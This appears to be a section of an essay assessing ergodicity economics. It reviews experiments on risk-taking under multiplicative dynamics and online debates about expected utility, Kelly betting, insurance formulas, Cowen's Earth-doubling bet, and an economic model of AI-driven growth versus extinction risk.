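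In a 2022 online study from Brussels, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues gave economics students an imaginary €1,000 to start with. They showed them the actual numbers and offered two bets with the same expected value, one riskier than the other. Under additive dynamics both bets have the same long-run growth rate, but under multiplicative dynamics the safer one always grows faster. Some students saw a clock counting up beside each choice, meant to make them answer more intuitively.

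The clock made no difference to additive choices. In the multiplicative part, students with a clock chose the safer bet significantly more often than those without one. The researchers conclude that intuition favours long-run growth, and suggest that training in expected values may have influenced the students without a clock. The study's main test compares students with and without a clock under the same dynamics, and the researchers deliberately avoided comparing risk-taking between additive and multiplicative bets. Skjold and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as finding that people under time pressure were more cautious with multiplicative bets than with additive ones.

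The result is weak evidence for the theory for other reasons too. Prizes for the highest final capital reward risk-taking, since coming last is no worse than coming seventh. The researchers didn't fit or compare any models of utility. The test also seems to treat each student's answers to different bets as independent. One cautious student can raise the figures for all the bets, so the result is probably less certain than it looks.

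Skjold and colleagues designed their 2026 Copenhagen study to address criticism of the first one. They registered the design and analysis in advance, and planned to stop once they had at least 50 participants and strong evidence either way. They recruited 68 people without quantitative training and excluded ten, eight of whom hadn't learned the images well enough. In each session, participants again learned how nine images changed their wealth, but this time they saw their wealth change after every choice. Their bonus was proportional to their final points and averaged 500 kroner, about $75.

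The group's estimated η was 0.10 under additive dynamics (95% interval −0.08 to 0.27) and 1.06 under multiplicative dynamics (0.66 to 1.46). All 58 participants had a higher η under multiplicative dynamics. The data favoured the growth model over a model with a fixed η for each person by a factor of about 10¹²¹.

That number shows how badly a fixed η fits, but not that the growth model beats every alternative, because the study didn't test prospect theory or a model of people who plan for the final payout. The statistical model also pulled each person's estimate towards the group average, which makes participants look more alike than they are. Even so, people who were more cautious in one session tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44.

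Supporters of the theory have produced most of this evidence. The 2026 study has five authors, including Peters and Hulme, and all of them signed the reply to Ford and Kay, as did Vanhoyweghen and his co-author Vincent Ginis. Hulme also led the 2021 experiment. Peters wrote in a blog post, *The Copenhagen experiment*, before that experiment was published that he had no part in designing or running it. No independent team has yet repeated the comparison of η across dynamics.

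### What a change in risk-taking can show

The two Copenhagen studies are good evidence that people take fewer risks when gains and losses are multiplicative rather than additive. Skjold and colleagues found this shift in both the first and second halves of the choices, so it didn't depend on participants still learning. Both studies also show that a fixed isoelastic function, applied to game wealth one choice at a time, describes these participants' choices poorly.

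The experiments don't show that participants were trying to maximise growth. In the 2021 study, the additive images were evenly spaced in kroner and the multiplicative ones were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. A participant could have ranked the nine images and picked the pair with the better total rank. Those choices would have looked like linear utility on the additive day and logarithmic utility on the multiplicative day, even if the participant had never thought about growth. The spacing in the 2026 study was less regular, but close enough to even that ranking would give similar results. The researchers ruled out some simple habits, such as repeating a choice that had just paid off, but they don't report testing for ranking. An experiment with unevenly spaced images could separate ranking from growth maximisation.

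A change in behaviour also can't show that the new behaviour is rational. A participant in the 2026 study who wanted the highest expected bonus should have stayed close to risk neutral in both sessions, apart from the effects of the bonus limit and the researchers' controls on extreme wealth. By moving to an η of about 1, participants gave up some expected pay for a better typical result. Whether that was a good choice depends on whether a person should want steady growth or the highest average, which the data can't establish.

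None of the three studies offered participants insurance. Participants chose between two risky gambles and could not pay a fee to get rid of a risk or collect one for taking it on. A direct test could use the shipowner's voyage. The theory predicts that he will pay up to $2,038 for cover if his gains and losses compound, but no more than the net premium of $1,700 if they stay fixed in dollars.

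## Arguments on LessWrong and the EA Forum about expected utility, insurance and extinction risk

Ergodicity economics also has readers on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, and on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, which is about how to do the most good with one's money and time. Many users of both sites treat expected utility theory as the standard of rational choice. Some apply it to decisions that could affect everyone who will ever live, so a flaw in the theory would matter a great deal to them.

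### Whether a long run favours growth

A group of LessWrong readers in Seattle spent about five hours at their meetups trying to work out what Peters was claiming, and came away unimpressed. They noted that under expected utility theory, someone with a risk-averse utility function would already turn down the coin from the first section. They also suspected Peters of begging the question, because under multiplicative dynamics, assuming that people should maximise the growth rate of their wealth amounts to assuming logarithmic utility. This complaint is fair as long as the dynamics stay multiplicative, but it doesn't cover cases where they change, such as the $30 bet in the previous section.

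The group also asked whether a rich casino could ruin a risk-neutral gambler by offering only bets that favour the gambler. They sketched a proof that a casino with finite money can't make ruin as close to certain as it likes. A short argument supports them. Suppose the gambler has $100 and the casino has $999,900. Favourable bets never lower the gambler's expected wealth, so it stays at $100 or more, and he can never hold more than $1 million. He must therefore have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of not going broke (calculated here), though his chance of ruin could still be as high as 99.99%.

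A long comment under the group's notes examines the idea that growth matters because people face many gambles in a row. Planning further ahead would not make a risk-neutral bettor switch from staking everything to using the Kelly criterion. Each time she stakes all her wealth on the coin, her expected wealth is multiplied by 1.05, however much she has. A dollar is therefore worth $1.05 to her before the last toss, $1.10 before the last two, and so on. Each extra toss raises the value of every dollar by the same factor, so her choice stays the same. Over 100 tosses, staking all her wealth each time multiplies her expected wealth by 131, while staking a quarter of it, the Kelly share, multiplies it by 3.5.

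The quarter stake leaves a player richer than staking everything in 96% of histories after 100 tosses, and in all but about one in 20 million after 1,000 tosses (calculated here). The usual argument for Kelly betting leaves out the rare lucky histories because they are so improbable, but a risk-neutral bettor's expected gain comes from them. Preferring the rule that almost always wins is a different criterion from maximising expected wealth, and it needs its own defence.

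Paul Samuelson made the same point decades earlier. In his 1979 paper *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big*, he argued that a person who doesn't have logarithmic utility has no reason to act as if she did, however long she plays. In 1963 he had shown that "choose whatever will probably leave you ahead" isn't a consistent rule. Suppose A pays $4 with 60% probability and $1 otherwise, B always pays $3, and C pays $5 with 40% probability and $2 otherwise. A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, but C beats A 64% of the time. The growth rule avoids such circles because it gives each gamble a single number, but you can use that number to predict which gamble will probably win only when the run is long enough.

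The commenter tried to turn "what typically happens" into a rule for single choices as well, by maximising the median outcome, but then rejected the rule because a median ignores anything that happens less than half the time. Someone who followed it would accept a 40% chance of death in return for an extra dollar.

One argument for maximising growth did convince the commenter. Investors who come close to maximising growth eventually own nearly all the money in a market, so the remaining investors will probably behave as if they had logarithmic utility. This could explain why people avoid risk in the way the theory predicts, but it doesn't show that investors with other goals are making a mistake.

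### The independence axiom

Ihor Kendiukhov's LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) makes the bolder claim that growth maximisers are right to break one of the axioms of expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms must maximise the expected value of some utility function. Kendiukhov disputes the fourth, the independence axiom, which holds that a preference between two lotteries is unchanged when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Kendiukhov compares it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried to prove for centuries before they found consistent geometries without it.

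The usual defence of the axiom is that people who violate it can be exploited. Suppose someone prefers lottery A to lottery B, but prefers B when a coin toss might replace whichever one she holds with a third lottery, C. She starts with A and pays a dollar before the toss to switch to B. If the coin then rules out C, she pays another dollar to switch back to A, which leaves her with the lottery she started with and two dollars less.

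Kendiukhov replies that this works only on someone who reconsiders halfway. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that independence follows if people carry out their plans and their choices depend only on what can still happen. A person who meets the first condition but not the second can violate independence without losing money, because she refuses the second trade. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. According to Kendiukhov, a growth maximiser is resolute because she picks the best strategy for the whole sequence of gambles and sticks to it.

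The logic about exploitation is sound, but a growth maximiser is a poor example of it. One reader pointed out that any consistent agent can be described as sticking to a plan. Kendiukhov needed a case in which the growth maximiser follows her plan even though she would choose differently if she reconsidered, and he didn't give one. Kelly's gambler, whose tips are right 60% of the time, plans to stake 20% of his money on every bet. If he works out the best stake again before each bet, he gets 20% every time, so he doesn't need to be resolute to follow the plan.

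It also isn't clear that a growth maximiser violates independence. Under multiplicative dynamics she ranks gambles by the expected logarithm of wealth, and any ranking by the expected value of one fixed function satisfies the axiom. Kendiukhov's argument relies on the function changing with the dynamics. He says that if C is a multiplicative process, the whole package is multiplicative and she may prefer A, but if C is additive she may prefer B. He gives no numbers, and it's hard to see how he could without a rule for which function applies when a coin toss decides between additive and multiplicative dynamics.

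Another reader argued that a person who always maximises the expected logarithm of her *final* wealth would make the same choices as the growth maximiser. She would bet by the Kelly criterion when gains compound and be almost risk neutral about small fixed sums, as a very rich insurer is. Kendiukhov replied that the two rules still differ, because the growth rule is exactly risk neutral under additive dynamics.

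The reader is closer to the truth than Kendiukhov allows. Under logarithmic utility, a bettor with $30 should reject the bet from the previous section if there is only one toss. But if she can stop whenever she likes and cares only about her final wealth, she should start playing once enough tosses are on offer (worked here). She can stop whenever she has $11 or less, so she never risks having nothing, and she has some chance of winning without limit. The two rules still disagree if she begins with $10. The growth rule then favors playing if she can go into debt, but logarithmic utility never does.

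The theory may also break a different axiom, completeness, which requires that a person can compare any two options. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1, and another offers a 99% chance of multiplying your wealth by 100 and a 1% chance of losing a millionth of it. No single function of wealth makes both gambles ergodic. Kendiukhov responded by using a different function for each, but then one score is in dollars per round and the other is a percentage. If both gambles are repeated forever, steady percentage growth eventually overtakes any steady gain in dollars, so the growth rule can rank them. But the rule gives no way to compare the two scores for someone who will face each gamble only a few times. Lawson's axioms don't provide one either, because they describe preferences that a single ergodic function can represent.

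Elliott Thornley replied to Kendiukhov with an objection to resolute choice that he took from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. When the time comes to carry out the plan, the resolute chooser either acts against her preferences, which looks irrational, or has changed them to fit the plan, in which case she has given up the preferences she was supposed to be defending. Kendiukhov answered that a growth maximiser avoids both problems because she cares about the whole path of her wealth, and that preference never changes. But her future growth doesn't depend on how the coin might have landed, and if she never feels a conflict, she isn't an example of someone who violates independence without bad consequences.

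Kendiukhov also appeals to the Allais paradox, the best-known violation of the independence axiom. Most people prefer a certain €1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of €1 million, a 10% chance of €5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million. Together these choices violate the axiom, because the second pair is the first with an 89% chance of €1 million removed from both options. Kendiukhov thinks the choices are sensible, since only the first pair offers certainty. They may be, but the growth rule doesn't predict them. With compounding wealth, it recommends the riskier option in both pairs to anyone who owns more than about ten cents (calculated here).

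### A formula for household insurance

Entropic Thoughts' *When Is Insurance Worth It?*, a blog post that also appeared on LessWrong, applies the growth calculation to ordinary policies. For a household with wealth W, a premium P, and possible losses of size cᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, the value of full cover is:

V = ln(W − P) − (1 − Σpᵢ)·ln W − Σpᵢ·ln(W − cᵢ)

The household should buy the policy if V is positive. This is the shipowner's calculation from the second section, except that it allows for several different accidents and leaves out the profit from the voyage.

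The post's main example is a motorcycle owner with $25,000. The owner has a 33% chance of needing a $2,000 repair during the year and a 1 in 40 chance of losing the motorcycle, which would cost $8,000. The expected loss is $860, and the insurer charges $900. By the formula, the most the owner should pay is $912, so the owner should buy. For an owner with $32,000, the limit drops to $899, so that owner should refuse. If the owner has to pay the first $500 of each claim (the deductible), the policy is worthwhile only for someone with less than $10,000.

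The margin is only $12, so the answer depends heavily on guessed probabilities. If the chance of a repair is 30% instead of 33%, the limit falls to $852 (calculated here). The post says that people don't know these probabilities but that almost anyone can learn to estimate them well. Few owners could tell 30% from 33% for a particular motorcycle, though. The formula is more useful for large losses, where the limit is far enough from the premium that a rough estimate is enough.

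The formula can also give very strange results. A reader on LessWrong entered wealth of $10,000 and a 50% chance of losing $9,999, and found that the formula gave $9,900 as a premium worth paying. The arithmetic is correct, because without insurance the person ends up with either $10,000 or $1, and that gamble has the same expected logarithm of wealth as a certain $100. Most people would rather take the gamble than pay almost everything they have to avoid it.

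Much of the trouble comes from what counts as wealth. If a person with a job and $10,000 in the bank loses all but a dollar of her savings, she still has her future pay. If that pay is worth another $50,000 to her today, the most she should pay for insurance falls from $9,900 to $5,227 (calculated here), only slightly more than the expected loss of about $5,000. But counting future pay as wealth overstates what she has if she can't borrow against it and needs the money now, so the right figure is somewhere between the two.

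Bankruptcy law also limits how much she can lose. Suppose the $9,999 is a debt to someone else, and a court would let her keep $3,000 and cancel the rest of the debt. The most she would pay for insurance is then $4,523, which is less than any insurer could charge without losing money on average (calculated here). So she goes uninsured, and her creditor bears part of the risk.

Entropic Thoughts concedes that maximising growth is too aggressive for most people and suggests entering a lower figure for wealth to get more cautious advice. This improves the advice about the motorcycle but makes the advice about the $9,999 loss even more extreme.

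The formula leaves out other benefits of insurance. Jeff Kaufman's *Non-Obvious Benefits of Insurance* (2024) notes that health insurers negotiate lower prices with doctors, which would make a policy worth having even for someone as rich as the insurer. Home insurers know about hazards that owners have never heard of, such as certain brands of electrical panel. Two people who share a pet may find it easier to split a premium than to agree on how much to spend when the animal is ill. Kaufman still thinks the formula works for things like his mandolin, his computer or a flight, which are too small a part of his wealth to be worth insuring.

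### Betting the world

The most extreme version of the argument concerns a loss that nobody could insure. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether he would take, and keep taking, a hypothetical bet with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided that the new Earths really existed and didn't interact with ours, and that the game ended at some point.

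Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.22, so someone who is risk neutral about Earths should play. But there is only about a 0.12% chance (0.51 to the power of 10) of ending with 1,024 Earths, and about a 99.88% chance of ending with none.

An EA Forum post uses a story about a village to show when risk neutrality makes sense. All 1,024 villagers have a fatal parasite, and a pharmacist will cure one of them at random for each gold coin. You have one coin, and you can repeatedly bet all your coins with a 51% chance of doubling them and a 49% chance of losing them. Each villager has a 1 in 1,024 chance of living if you spend the coin now, but a 1 in 840 chance if you bet ten times first, so every villager should want you to bet. A reader pointed out that if you could split the coin and stake as little as you liked,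 Kelly betting, which here means staking 2% of your gold each time, would eventually save everyone. It would take about 35,000 bets on average (calculated here). Cowen's bet doesn't allow this because it always stakes the whole Earth.

Another EA Forum post argues that ergodicity explains what is wrong with Cowen's bet. It recommends expected value for single gambles and repeated additive ones, and the growth rule for repeated multiplicative ones. The post simulates a version of the bet with a 90% chance of doubling and a 10% chance of destruction. The last of 500 simulated worlds was destroyed after 59 of the planned 200 rounds. The author wants to count every life equally and still refuse such bets.

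The replies on the forum are mostly critical, and rightly so. Someone who is risk neutral about lives already knows, without seeing the simulation, that repeated play almost always ends in destruction, and she accepts this for the tiny chance of an enormous number of lives. Someone who dislikes that result can use an ordinary risk-averse utility function. With square-root utility, for example, a round of Cowen's original bet is worth 0.51 × √2, or 0.72, compared with 1 for leaving the Earth alone. She could also refuse the bet because she doesn't think a new Earth makes up for the deaths of everyone on this one.

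Ford, who wrote the 2023 critique of ergodicity economics with John Kay, pointed out in a comment that any finite series of gambles can be rewritten as a single one. Two tosses of Peters's coin are the same as one gamble with a 25% chance of losing 64%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of gaining 125%. Ten rounds of Cowen's bet are one gamble with a 0.12% chance of 1,024 Earths. The post's rule is to maximize growth in a series of gambles and expected value in a single gamble, so it gives two answers to the same question.

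The post also treats extinction as an infinite loss because the future could go on forever. Another reader showed that this doesn't follow. If the risk of extinction is constant at 0.1% a year and life stays as good as it is now, the expected future is worth 1,000 years of the present. The total becomes infinite only if life improves exponentially, and at least as fast as the chance of survival falls. The reader doubted that this could last, since even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light would grow only with the cube of time.

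The post's practical example is research to find dangerous viruses so that scientists can prepare vaccines. Each project may look good by expected value, but a laboratory leak could start the pandemic that the research was meant to prevent. Someone who funds 20 such projects, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, runs an 18% risk overall. This is a useful warning for anyone who judges each grant alone, but an expected value calculation for all 20 projects would also show this risk if it included leaks.

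A more basic problem is that the growth rule gives any chance of total loss a score of minus infinity, as with the insurer that could go bankrupt. A policy with a 1% risk of extinction therefore scores the same as one with a 10% risk. By this rule, people should give up almost everything they have to reduce the risk from 1% to zero, but nothing to reduce it from 10% to 1%. Since the risk is never exactly zero, the rule can't guide any real decision about extinction.

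Giving extinction a very low but finite value would restore a ranking, but the ranking would then depend heavily on the value chosen. Suppose a policy doubles the value of the world with 99% probability and destroys it with 1% probability. The policy raises the expected logarithm, and so passes, if destruction is counted as leaving a millionth of the present value, but lowers it, and so fails, if the fraction left is 10 to the power of −100 (calculated here). Ergodicity economics gives no basis for choosing between these figures.

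Logarithmic utility doesn't have to treat extinction this way. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones applies it to people's consumption while they are alive and gives being dead a utility of zero. In a simple version of his model, artificial intelligence makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the gains. If a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption, the value of stopping after T years is e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T).

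This is highest when T is 40. By then consumption is 55 times its starting level, and there is a 33% chance that everyone has died. The result depends strongly on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If η is 2 instead of 1, society should stop after about four and a half years, when the chance that everyone has died is about 4%.
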